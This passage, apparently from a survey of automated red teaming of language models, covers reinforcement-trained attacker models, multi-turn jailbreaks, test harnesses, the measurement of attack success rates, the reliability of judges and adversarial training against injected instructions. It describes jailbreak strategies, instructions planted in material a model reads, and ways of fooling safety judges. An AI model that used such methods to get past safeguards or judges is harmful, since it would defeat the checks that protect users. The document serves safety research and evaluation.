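change in weights = step size × (reward − expected reward) × ∇ log P(question)

where P(question) is the probability that the attacker writes that question. If a question earns 2.3 when the attacker expected 0.69, the update makes the question more likely. The reward enters as an ordinary number, so nobody has to calculate how it would change if a word in the question changed. It can come from a classifier, or from a short program that looks for phone numbers. The tester needs only the target's replies.

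Liu and colleagues had trained an attacker in a similar way in 2019, but to elicit one chosen reply at a time. Eliciting any reply that the judge flags is easier, but training for it encourages the attacker to keep producing whichever failure is easiest to repeat.

### More successes, fewer kinds of attack

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured this narrowing in newer models. The attacker had 14 billion parameters and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. For each harmful goal, the attacker wrote 16 messages, and its only reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Training compared each message with the others for the same goal:

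advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 messages succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. A success gets the same advantage whether it is a new idea or a near copy of the other three, so the reward does not favour variety. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal.

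After every second update of the attacker, Tava also trained the target to refuse the messages that had just succeeded. To measure how varied the attacker's messages were, he took the average distance between the embeddings of eight messages with the same goal. He then divided it by the same average for the untrained attacker. After 24 updates, this ratio was between 0.61 and 0.63 in three runs. Over the same period, the attacker's success rate against the original, untrained target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

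In two runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before declining, so a tester who measured it only early in training would have seen only the increase. Tava also looked at intermediate results before deciding when to stop, which makes the statistical intervals less reliable than they appear, although the three runs ended close together.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that the attacker's variety fell faster when the target was left unchanged. After 12 updates, variety was at 0.50 of its original level, compared with 0.89 when the target kept learning. A changing target seems to force the attacker to keep looking for new attacks, rather than cause the narrowing by closing off old ones. Messages that resembled earlier successes were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those that resembled earlier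 failures, so an attacker rewarded for success will tend to concentrate on them. The experiment had only one run per condition, so it can't prove that the reward causes the narrowing.

The obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for variety as well as success. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports an experiment in which the extra reward slightly lowered success on goals like those used in training but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With some other settings, adding this reward made training collapse, and the attacker almost never succeeded. A developer who wants wide coverage may do better to combine several attackers, including weak but varied ones such as plain sampling.

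### Why one message is not enough

The model's input includes earlier turns, so whether its next reply is harmful depends on the whole conversation so far. The number of possible conversations grows quickly with length. If an attacker chooses from 100 possible messages at each turn, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences of eight messages.

Let pₜ be the chance of a harmful reply at turn t, given a conversation that has produced none so far. The chance of at least one in T turns is

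1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

Suppose that a chatbot fails on 3% of first messages. If the chance of failure stays at 3% on every turn, the chance of at least one failure in eight turns is about 22%. If each turn instead raises the chance of failure on the next by one percentage point, to 10% on the eighth, the chance of at least one failure is about 42%. The rise from 3% to 22% comes from having more attempts, so only the further rise to 42% comes from the effect of earlier turns on later ones.

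Perez and colleagues let their attacker and chatbot talk for up to eight messages each, with 4,000 conversations per method. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on, as it had with Facebook's crowdworkers. An offensive reply was also more likely when all the earlier ones had been offensive. They concluded that a system should end such conversations early. That is sensible, but the pattern may also arise because some conversations are about touchier subjects from the start. A tester could check this by replacing the first offensive reply with a harmless one and continuing the same conversation.

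### Longer conversations in 2026

In *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) sent 989 requests about financial wrongdoing to nine models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. If the first message failed, an attacker model continued the conversation for up to five rounds in total, guided by comments from three judge models. The table gives the percentage of requests that had drawn a harmful answer by the end of each round for four of the models.

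| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 53.3 | 76.3 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 95.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4 | 65.0 | 72.2 | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.5 | 95.9 | 98.2 | 99.1 | 99.5 |

The ranking changes with the length of the test. Nemotron was the safest of the nine models after one message, but by the fifth round Qwen3-30B-A3B was much safer. A bank that chose between them using single-message tests would have picked the model that failed more often in longer attacks.

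These totals can only rise, because the attacker returned only to requests that had not yet worked. The share of remaining requests that succeeded in each new round is more informative. It was 49%, 54%, 44% and 34% for Nemotron, and 14%, 21%, 16% and 15% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Neither model became steadily easier to attack, so much of the increase may come from repeated attempts. But the requests left in later rounds were the most difficult, which could hide a real weakening in the models' resistance. Giving the attacker four fresh conversations instead of four more turns would help separate these explanations.

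The rates for the first message are high partly because the test's system prompt encouraged frank explanations of financial crime, whereas a bank would normally instruct its chatbot to do the opposite. Dimino and colleagues also suggest that models detect openly violent requests more easily than financial misconduct that looks like ordinary professional work.

Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *ADVERSA*, got a very different result with three leading commercial models of the time, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. An attacker model pursued five harmful goals against each one, in conversations of up to ten rounds. It succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times on the first message and once on the second. In the others, the models settled into refusing by the later rounds, with no sign that repeated attempts made them more likely to comply.

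Fifteen conversations are too few to establish a success rate. Even if they were independent, four successes would be compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 8% to 55%. The attacker may also have been poor at long conversations, because its training examples were single messages. In earlier trials with up to 30 turns, it began to stray from its goal after about 15 and ended up thanking the target for its insights. During the main test, it refused to write an attack three times, each time against Gemini, which made Gemini look more resistant than it was. Unlike the attacker in the financial study, it never received the judges' scores for the replies.

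In *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026) report a third pattern. They tested two small IBM models after ordinary training and after training with LLMON, a format that marks which parts of the input are instructions and which are only material to read. Their multi-turn attacker had 20 turns and used a version of Crescendo, the gradual approach described in the NIST taxonomy. The table compares the three evaluations.

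| Evaluation | Systems tested | Turn limit | Success with one message | Success in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimino and colleagues | Nine models, 8 to 72 billion parameters | 5 | 53–92% | 80–99.5% |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Three leading commercial models | 10 | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Shbita and colleagues, ordinary training | IBM models, 3 and 8 billion parameters | 20 | 82% and 91% | 85% and 85% |
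| Shbita and colleagues, LLMON training | The same two sizes | 20 | 63% and 67% | 72% and 63% |

For both versions of the larger IBM model, the conversations succeeded less often than the single messages. Those single messages were already disguised in several ways, so they were stronger than a first attempt in a conversation. *MultiBreak* (2026), a collection of multi-turn attacks, also compared its conversations with strong single messages, which an automated tool wrote for the same harmful goals. Its conversations succeeded more often than the single messages, and their success rate rose with the number of turns.

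*MT-JailBench* (2026) explains why such results are hard to reconcile. A multi-turn attack involves deciding when to retry, change direction or stop, as well as how to word each message. One attack may beat another because these decisions are better, or only because its designers allowed it more attempts. The evaluations in the table differ in all these respects, and in their goals and judges. They justify testing whole conversations, but they don't give a general figure for how much riskier a conversation is than a single message.

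### Turning a few seeds into thousands of prompts

Developers need to repeat such tests on many systems, so they use test harnesses, programs that run a collection of attacks and record the results. Shbita and colleagues used one called ARES. It applied eight strategies, ranging from asking directly to the 20-turn conversation, to each of 808 seed prompts from five datasets. This produced about 15,000 attack prompts.

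Another harness, garak, is an open-source program that Leon Derczynski first released in 2023 and Nvidia now supports. Its three main parts are probes, which carry out the attacks; generators, which connect the program to the system under test; and detectors, which check whether each reply counts as a failure. The system under test can be anything that takes in text and returns text, so a developer can test a model alone and then the complete chatbot with its filters.

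A harness covers combinations of known goals and known strategies. This is useful because a system may refuse a request in one form and answer it in another, and few people would patiently try every combination. But 15,000 prompts from 808 seeds are not 15,000 independent tests. If m is the number of prompts per seed and ρ is the correlation between results from the same seed, a standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent prompts is

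n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If results for versions of the same seed had a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, the 15,000 prompts would provide about as much information as 1,500 independent prompts. If every version of a seed always gave the same result, they would provide only as much as 808.

An overall success rate also depends on the mix of attacks. For the smaller IBM model with LLMON training, 15% of attacks hidden in material the model was reading succeeded, compared with 63% of direct attacks and 72% of conversations. With equal numbers of each, the average would be 50%. With 80% hidden attacks and 10% of each other kind, it would be 26%. Shbita and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the three rates separately. They also report that the model resisted 90% of hidden attacks that resembled its training examples and 79% of those that did not, so a test using only familiar attacks would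 have overstated its protection.

None of these percentages estimates how often ordinary users will see a harmful reply, because nobody draws the seeds from a sample of those users' messages. The seeds also limit which harms a test can find. A general collection is unlikely to include a question about the maximum dose of a particular painkiller, and creating more versions of its prompts is unlikely to produce one, so the pharmacy would have to write that seed itself.

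Dimino and colleagues asked financial experts to write seeds for their field and used a language model to expand them into 989 requests. These cover 34 kinds of wrongdoing, with 28 to 31 requests for each. This even coverage makes weak spots easier to find, but it gives fraud with digital collectibles about as much weight as money laundering in the average success rate. To estimate its own risk, a bank would have to reweight the results by how often it expects each kind of request and how much damage a harmful answer could do.

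## How attack success is judged and counted

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test goals, that count as successful under a stated rule. A goal is something the attacker wants from the system, such as a phishing email. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading, because published rates generally give the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A goal usually counts as achieved if at least one reply passes the judge, however many attempts that took:

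success rate = goals with at least one successful reply ÷ all goals

### One experiment, three rates

The reported success rate depends heavily on the unit counted. In Owiredu-Ashley's test of three commercial models, the attacker succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations (26.7%). Of the 112 replies in the 15 conversations, four were harmful (3.6%). The attacker achieved three of its five goals (60%), each against at least one model.

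All three figures are correct, but the rate per reply is the hardest to interpret because each conversation stopped at its first success. Conversations in which attacks kept failing ran for up to ten rounds, so they contributed many more replies to the total.

### Trying again

If each of K attempts has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success, calculated as for the turns of a conversation, is

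1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 98% for 392. The increase comes entirely from making more attempts, since the model's vulnerability stays the same.

The average chance of success per attempt isn't enough to predict the effect of retries. Suppose two chatbots each face 100 harmful requests and give a harmful reply 1% of the time on average. The first has a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply to each request, so an attacker who tries each request 100 times will succeed with about 63 of them. The second always gives a harmful reply to one request and never to the others, so the attacker will succeed with one.

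Sampling settings matter for the same reason. Under greedy decoding, a model gives the same reply to the same prompt, so 100 identical attempts are no better than one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 under 49 decoding settings and sampled 49 replies per request under each setting. The success rate for a single reply stayed at around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which is enough to produce a success over many attempts.

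This may explain why temperature seemed to matter so little in Dimino and colleagues' study of financial wrongdoing. The success rate for single messages changed by less than four percentage points between greedy decoding and a temperature of 1 for each of the nine models. A test with many retries might have found a larger effect.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured the effect of retries alone. They sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model. None succeeded with one attempt per request, but with 100 attempts per request, a judge model counted half as successful. One of the researchers put the figure at about 42% after an informal reading. One refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the same request next time.

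An attack that gets many attempts should be compared with simply repeating the undisguised request. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 160 undisguised requests 50 times each, at a very high temperature, and got at least one success for 83% of them. In an earlier study that used the same requests and a similar number of attempts, the best of 17 attacks on the same model reached 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but much of the attacks' success may have come from repeated attempts rather than clever wording.

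### Replies that comply but don't help

The simplest automatic judge searches a reply for refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none, so a gibberish reply can pass.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a judge, StrongREJECT, that also considers whether a reply would help the attacker:

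score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates the reply from 1 to 5 on how specific it is and how convincing it is, and the formula uses these ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that doesn't refuse but has no usable content.

Five people rated 1,361 replies by how far each reply served the attacker's purpose. The table shows how much higher or lower each judge scored the replies, on average, than the people did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

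| Judge | Average difference from human score |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 |
| Language model asked whether the reply is a refusal | +0.35 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.01 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 |

The phrase search also ranked the attacks badly. For GPT-3.5, its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the attacks it ranked higher tended to be those people found less effective. The comparison favours StrongREJECT, though, because its designers built it for the criterion the human raters used, while moderation filters are built to detect offensive text.

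Souly and colleagues explained the inflated scores by showing that attacks can make a model's answers worse. They applied 37 attacks to a model retrained to stop refusing, so any drop in quality had to come from the attack. They also tested the attacks on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both cases, the attacks that best overcame refusals tended to produce worse answers.

Nguyen and colleagues found the same problem two years later. A phrase search counted 144 of 150 translation attacks on three small models as successful, a trained classifier counted 94, and a judge model using the StrongREJECT instructions counted 4. The researchers then read the 50 replies that the classifier's selection step had chosen for one model. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English.

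No judge was always the strictest. For an attack that hides the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier counted no successes, while a judge using the StrongREJECT instructions counted 56 out of 150. Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong, because they may be applying different definitions of success.

### Small errors and rare failures

A judge with a low error rate can still greatly overstate the rate of harmful replies when they are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and that a judge catches 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 9 harmful replies and 49.5 of the 990 harmless ones. The reported rate is 58.5 in 1,000, or about 5.9%, when the true rate is 1%, and only about 15% of the flags are correct.

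In general,

reported rate = c × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

where c is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. A tester who knows both can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − f) / (c − f)

This gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 1%, which is correct. But if the tester believes f is 4% instead of 5%, the answer is 2.2%, and if they believe it is 6%, the answer is negative. The correction works only if somebody has measured the judge's errors very accurately.

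A judge's errors can also make two equally safe systems look different, even when its overall accuracy is the same for both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks truly succeed half the time against each system, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge catches 76% of harmful replies from the first system and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

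Repeated attempts produce more false positives as well as more real failures. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will count an attack as successful for about 63% of goals after 100 attempts each, even if every reply was harmless. A model with a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, scored by a perfect judge, would produce the same rate. A judge accurate enough to score single replies may therefore be useless when one flagged reply in 100 counts as success.

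### How accurate are current judges?

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automatic judges with majority votes by human raters on 596 replies. It measured precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful replies that are flagged. A classifier trained for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models used as judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

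Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of reported successes to real ones. For the classifier this ratio is 1.17, so it overcounted harmful replies by 17%. Even with the best recall and the worst precision in their ranges, the language models would report at most 80% of the real number. The one with a recall of 0.06 would report at most 7%, which would make an unsafe chatbot look almost perfectly safe.

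These figures may not hold for a different chatbot. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges validated on one model's replies did worse on other models' replies, and that the effect of a new attack depended on the model attacked. In *MultiBreak*'s multi-turn tests, the success rates given by two recent judges differed by about 30% for two of the models. Another judge, a version of Llama Guard, marked many harmless answers as unsafe.

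A panel of judges can help if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges in the 1,000-reply example have the same error rates as before but err independently, and a flag requires two votes. The panel catches about 97% of harmful replies and wrongly flags only 0.7% of harmless ones. It flags 1.7% of all replies, compared with 5.9% for a single judge, and more than half of its flags are correct. But if the same replies fool all three judges, the panel is no better than any one of them.

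Owiredu-Ashley used a panel of three models to score replies from 1, a flat refusal, to 5, full compliance. All three gave high scores to each of the four successful attacks. Their scores differed mostly over whether a reply was a flat refusal or a softer one that acknowledged the topic (a 2), which doesn't affect the success rate. But in several other rounds, using a single judge would have produced a different verdict from the panel's.

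These results measure agreement rather than accuracy, since there were no human labels to compare them with. The judges were also the three models under test, so each one scored its own replies as well as the others'. They received only the latest reply, so they could have missed harmful information that a model spread over several turns.

### Attacking the judge

An attacker can also search for inputs that fool the models used as judges. *Unveiling the Achilles' Heel of NLG Evaluators* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this with automatic measures of text quality. Its method, AdvEval, uses a language model to write replies that a second judge model rates very differently from the measure under attack. For a conversation in which somebody asks whether a fish dish is good, AdvEval produced "You'll never eat better" as a good reply intended to get a low score from the measure, and "I have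 never had it" as a poor reply intended to get a high one.

In dialogue, Chen and colleagues report that AdvEval's success rate was 84.8% for good replies that received low scores and 92.5% for poor replies that received high scores. The second judge decided which replies were good, but when people checked a sample of the dialogue examples, they agreed with it on only 75%. Some of the reported successes were therefore probably cases in which the measure under attack was right. Training one of the measures on AdvEval's examples hardly reduced the success rate.

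Some judges fail on much simpler inputs. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models that check whether an answer is correct. GPT-4o accepted punctuation-only replies up to 35% of the time.

Safety judges can mistake harmful replies for safe ones. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* describes a white-box attack that made a trained classifier accept 21 of 30 harmful replies it had confidently flagged. Two people checked 80 replies that had fooled judges in the study's attacks and found that all 80 still contained the harmful content.

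An automated attacker can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend using one judge to guide the attack and another to report the result. They acknowledge that their study didn't fully do this.

### Weighing failures by severity

A success rate gives a vague remark about tax evasion the same weight as a complete plan for laundering money. Dimino and colleagues tried to correct this with a Risk-Adjusted Harm Score. Each of three judge models labels a reply as a refusal, a safe alternative (a refusal that adds acceptable general guidance) or harmful. It also rates the severity and notes whether the reply contains a legal or ethical disclaimer. The score for one reply is

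αS − (1 − α) × H × w × (1 − γd) − λE

S and H are the shares of judges that chose "safe alternative" and "harmful". The severity w is the average rating from the judges that chose "harmful", with 1/3 for low, 2/3 for medium and 1 for high. The share that noticed a disclaimer is d, and E measures disagreement among the judges, from 0 to 1. The study set α to 0.5, γ to 0.2 and λ to 0.1, then averaged the scores over all replies. Higher scores are better.

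Here is how the formula treats some invented replies:

| Judges' verdicts | Score |
|---|---|
| Three say safe alternative | +0.50 |
| Three say refusal | 0 |
| Three say harmful, low severity, no disclaimer | −0.17 |
| Two say harmful, medium severity, no disclaimer; one says refusal | −0.28 |
| Three say harmful, high severity, with disclaimer | −0.40 |
| Three say harmful, high severity, no disclaimer | −0.50 |

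The score can distinguish models with almost the same attack success rate. After five rounds of attack, Qwen3-32B had given harmful answers to 99.5% of requests and Olmo-3-32B-Think to 98.6%, but Olmo had the worse score, at −0.363 against Qwen's −0.338.

A weighted score can also rank models differently from a count of failures. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B failed on many more requests than Qwen3-30B-A3B, yet scored slightly better (−0.266 against −0.271). Whether that order is right depends on the weights, which are a matter of judgement.

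Combining everything in one number can give the same score to two chatbots that no bank would consider equally safe. A chatbot that refuses every request scores 0, and so does one that offers a safe alternative to half of the requests and gives severely harmful answers to the other half, because the +0.5s and −0.5s cancel out. Reporting the number of failures at each level of severity would avoid the problem, and Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend keeping compliance, severity and cost separate.

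### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. They give the example of a medical trial in which more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one. This wouldn't show that the new treatment is better, however many patients took part. They argue that comparisons of attacks often contain a similar mismatch.

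They require the quantities behind the two rates to be worth comparing, which means defining success, the population of goals and what the attacker may do. They also require the test to measure those quantities accurately.

In a 2023 study, a method that varied the decoding settings had a success rate of 89%, and a gradient-based attack had 31%, but the two were scored differently. The first method got 392 replies per request and was counted as successful if the best one passed, while the gradient-based attack got one reply. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the comparison can't show which method is more effective.

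A rate can also fail the accuracy condition because the test requests are badly chosen. The 160 "harmful" requests that Chouldechova and colleagues repeated 50 times include a question about how adult websites charge their subscribers. They examined the ten requests on political activities and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, would be borderline in seven and would be acceptable in two. A model that answers such requests isn't necessarily unsafe.

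Real attackers retry, which is a good reason to report a success rate based on the best of many attempts, but not to compare it with the rate for a single attempt. To make results more comparable, Souly and colleagues proposed a shared benchmark with the same requests and the same judge for everyone. This removes several sources of mismatch, but the judge may still make more mistakes on one system's replies than on another's.

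Experiments by Nguyen and colleagues support the argument. Against one model, an attack that repeatedly rewords the request succeeded on 64% of goals and the science-fiction attack on 32%, but the rewording attack was allowed up to 25 replies per goal and the other only one. When both were allowed up to five, the rewording attack fell to 16% and the science-fiction attack rose to 66%. The change also reduced the rewording attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal. The study covers 50 requests and three small models, and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment to measure how much the results vary by chance.

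### What a failed attack shows

A single harmful reply proves that the system can fail, and a person can check whether a reply is harmful by reading it. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", and their objections to success rates don't apply to it.

A failed search proves much less. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

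1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

After 300 failures, the true success rate could still be about 1%. All three of Owiredu-Ashley's conversations about violating someone's privacy failed, so by this formula the true success rate could be as high as 63%.

Even that limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind by the same attacker. Souly and colleagues tried 37 attacks on GPT-4o. The most effective one averaged 0.74 on StrongREJECT, and most of the others scored much lower. Taking the best attack for each request raised the average to 0.95. A developer who tested only one of the weaker attacks could have collected thousands of refusals and calculated a very tight statistical limit while learning almost nothing about the other attacks.

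For this reason, a report of a negative result should describe the attackers and their budget, and include a control like He and Glass's normal replies. Testers of current chatbots can run the same attacks on a model with known weaknesses. If the attacks fail there too, they may be ineffective.

### Fixed test sets and adaptive testers

With a fixed set of attack prompts, a developer can test two versions of a chatbot in exactly the same way. The statistical error is also easy to calculate. For the 313 requests in StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues give a margin of at most

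1.64 × √(0.25/313) = 0.046

at 90% confidence. This assumes that the requests are independent, which is doubtful for some collections. In AdvBench, which is older and widely used, 24 of the 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb.

Fixed prompts also become outdated, as collections of human attacks do. Souly and colleagues found that two gradient-based attacks worked on GPT-3.5 but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. They suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against such inputs.

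An adaptive tester responds to what the system does and can find weaknesses that a fixed set of attacks misses, as Dimino and colleagues did in their later rounds. But the result also depends on the tester. Owiredu-Ashley reports that in early trials GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks, so a chatbot tested with it would have faced few attacks.

A developer can use fixed prompts to check whether an update has made the chatbot worse, and adaptive testers to look for new failures. Nguyen and colleagues suggest reporting how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, which makes the results of adaptive tests easier to compare.

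### Estimating rare failures

Many dangerous failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary test. If a request produces a harmful reply once in 1,000 attempts, a test of 100 attempts will produce none about 90% of the time. If users send the request 10,000 times, at least one harmful reply is almost certain.

Testers can look harder where they expect failures, then weight the results by how common each kind of message is. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's messages are hostile. A random sample of 1,000 messages would contain only about ten of them, so a tester takes 500 hostile and 500 ordinary messages instead. If 25 of the hostile messages draw a harmful reply and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated overall rate is

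0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0% = 0.05%

Even if 500 ordinary messages produce no failures, the true failure rate for ordinary messages could still be about 0.6%. Because ordinary messages are so common, the overall failure rate could then be more than ten times the estimate. The tester would learn more from testing further ordinary messages than from testing further hostile ones.

Human checking can remove most of the judge's errors with moderate effort. In the earlier example, people would read about 59 flagged replies to find the 9 harmful ones, giving an estimate of 0.9% when the true rate is 1%. To find out what the judge missed, they would also need to read some of the 941 replies it passed. Only one of these is harmful, so a random sample of 100 would include it only about 11% of the time.

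A developer with access to the model's probabilities can directly calculate the chance that it will produce a specific sentence, even if observing that sentence by sampling would take hundreds of millions of replies. Like He and Glass's list, this method covers only sentences that somebody has thought to write down.

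## What test results are used for and which failures they miss

Suppose a tester sends a pharmacy's chatbot five harmless-looking messages, then gets it to explain how to exceed the safe dose with the sixth. The developer can write a better reply and train the model on it, or add a filter rule that blocks similar conversations. It can save the conversation as a regression test and rerun it on every new version to check that the fault hasn't come back. It can also count the failure in a published attack success rate, and consider it when deciding whether to release the chatbot and to whom.

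### Using one failure several times

These uses can conflict. Once the model has trained on the conversation, passing the regression test shows only that it has learned this one case. To find out whether it has learned anything more general, the developer has to keep some variants of the conversation out of training and test the model on those.

Conversations are also harder to rerun than single messages. A tester's third message responds to the chatbot's second reply, and may make no sense if a new version of the chatbot replies differently. The developer can keep the old replies and have the new version generate only the last one, but the new version might never have produced the earlier ones. Alternatively, an attacker model can pursue the same goal from the beginning, which is more realistic but changes the attack each time.

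One rerun is rarely enough to show that a new version has fixed a failure. If the old version failed in one attempt out of 20 and the new version fails just as often, the developer needs 59 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again.

A fix can reach some users and not others. In June 2026, Anthropic was about to release Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different filters. Anthropic reported in its system card (a developer's own report on how it tested a model) that some replies to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt, the developer's instructions to the model, on its chat service claude.ai. Changing the prompt is much quicker than retraining, but a company that builds its own chatbot on the model writes its own system prompt, so its customers may not benefit.

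Fixing a fault through the system prompt can cause later tests on claude.ai to miss it while the underlying model still has it. Anthropic has described running its tests on suicide and self-harm without the system prompt, to see the model's own tendencies more clearly. Such a test would still find the fault after the fix, even though claude.ai users were better protected.

A worse score doesn't necessarily stop a release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, although its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in conversations about surveillance and about influence operations. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asked what results would have changed Anthropic's mind about the biological and cybersecurity risks of a later model. Unless a developer names such a result in advance, outsiders can't tell how much the tests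 influenced the decision.

### Training a model on attacks

Adversarial training for a chatbot can have two steps. The model first learns to imitate good replies to a collection of attacks. It then writes its own replies, and reinforcement learning rewards the better ones.

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether training on single messages also protects a model in conversations. The researchers used two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts pictures as well as text. They expanded existing requests into conversations of up to ten turns, some harmless, some with a disguised risk and some openly adversarial. One language model played the user and another wrote the replies. The researchers kept only conversations in which every reply was safe and the replies were helpful on average, then trained Qwen to imitate them.

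For the second step, a "tutor" model scored each of Qwen's replies and wrote the next attack in response to it, so the attacks could follow the model's current weaknesses. The reward for a conversation was

λ × lowest score of any turn + (1 − λ) × average score

Suppose one conversation has four turns scoring 0.7 each, and another has three scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.1. Both average 0.7. With λ set to 0.5, the first earns 0.7 and the second only 0.4, so several good replies can't make up for one dangerous one.

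The table gives the percentage of safety tests that the 7-billion-parameter version passed. TIS and SaFeR-VLM are earlier methods that train on single messages.

| Extra training | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 24.7 |
| TIS | 82.5 | 36.7 |
| SaFeR-VLM | 74.5 | 55.2 |
| SaFeR-Steer, imitation only | 83.6 | 50.3 |
| SaFeR-Steer, both steps | 87.9 | 64.9 |

A developer who tested only single messages would have chosen TIS over SaFeR-VLM and got a much weaker model in conversation. SaFeR-Steer has the best score on both single-message and conversation tests, but its score is 23 points lower in conversation, a slightly larger drop than SaFeR-VLM's 19. Hu and colleagues nevertheless write that SaFeR-Steer closes the gap between the two kinds of test.

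A conversation could fail this test without containing a harmful reply. The judge model scored safety from −3 to 3 and gave a 2 to correct refusals that lectured the user. A conversation needed an average of at least 2.8 to pass, so three such refusals in ten turns were enough to fail it. Some of the improvement may therefore be in tone, but not all of it. When the researchers counted as failures only replies scored below 0, which the judge's instructions reserve for harmful ones, the estimated chance of getting through ten turns without a failure rose from 9% to 80%.

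The adaptive attacks contributed less than one would expect from the design. In tests on the smaller, 3-billion-parameter version, removing them lowered the pass rate in conversations from 55.5% to 51.1%, while removing the imitation step lowered it to 24.5%.

All these conversations came from the same process that produced the training data. To test unfamiliar attacks, Hu and colleagues ran the smaller version on SafeMT, a separate collection of conversations.

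| Turns in the conversation | Attack success before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 6.2% | 76% |
| 4 | 41.9% | 16.7% | 60% |
| 6 | 38.4% | 17.7% | 54% |
| 8 | 33.5% | 20.8% | 38% |

The training helped at every length, but it helped least in the longest conversations, which are the ones it was meant for.

Hu and colleagues also report large gains in helpfulness, but they measured it on the same safety tests and told the judge not to mark down correct refusals. The scores therefore can't show whether the trained model has started to refuse ordinary questions.

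Shbita and colleagues measured the effect of their LLMON training on ordinary tasks. In 130,000 of their training examples, they planted an instruction in material the model was only supposed to read, and the desired reply ignored that instruction. The table compares LLMON with conventional training. The first two rows show how often attacks from published collections succeeded, and the last row shows the average score over six kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and following instructions.

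| Test | 3B, conventional | 3B, LLMON | 8B, conventional | 8B, LLMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in text | 100% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| Instructions hidden in results from software tools | 99.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
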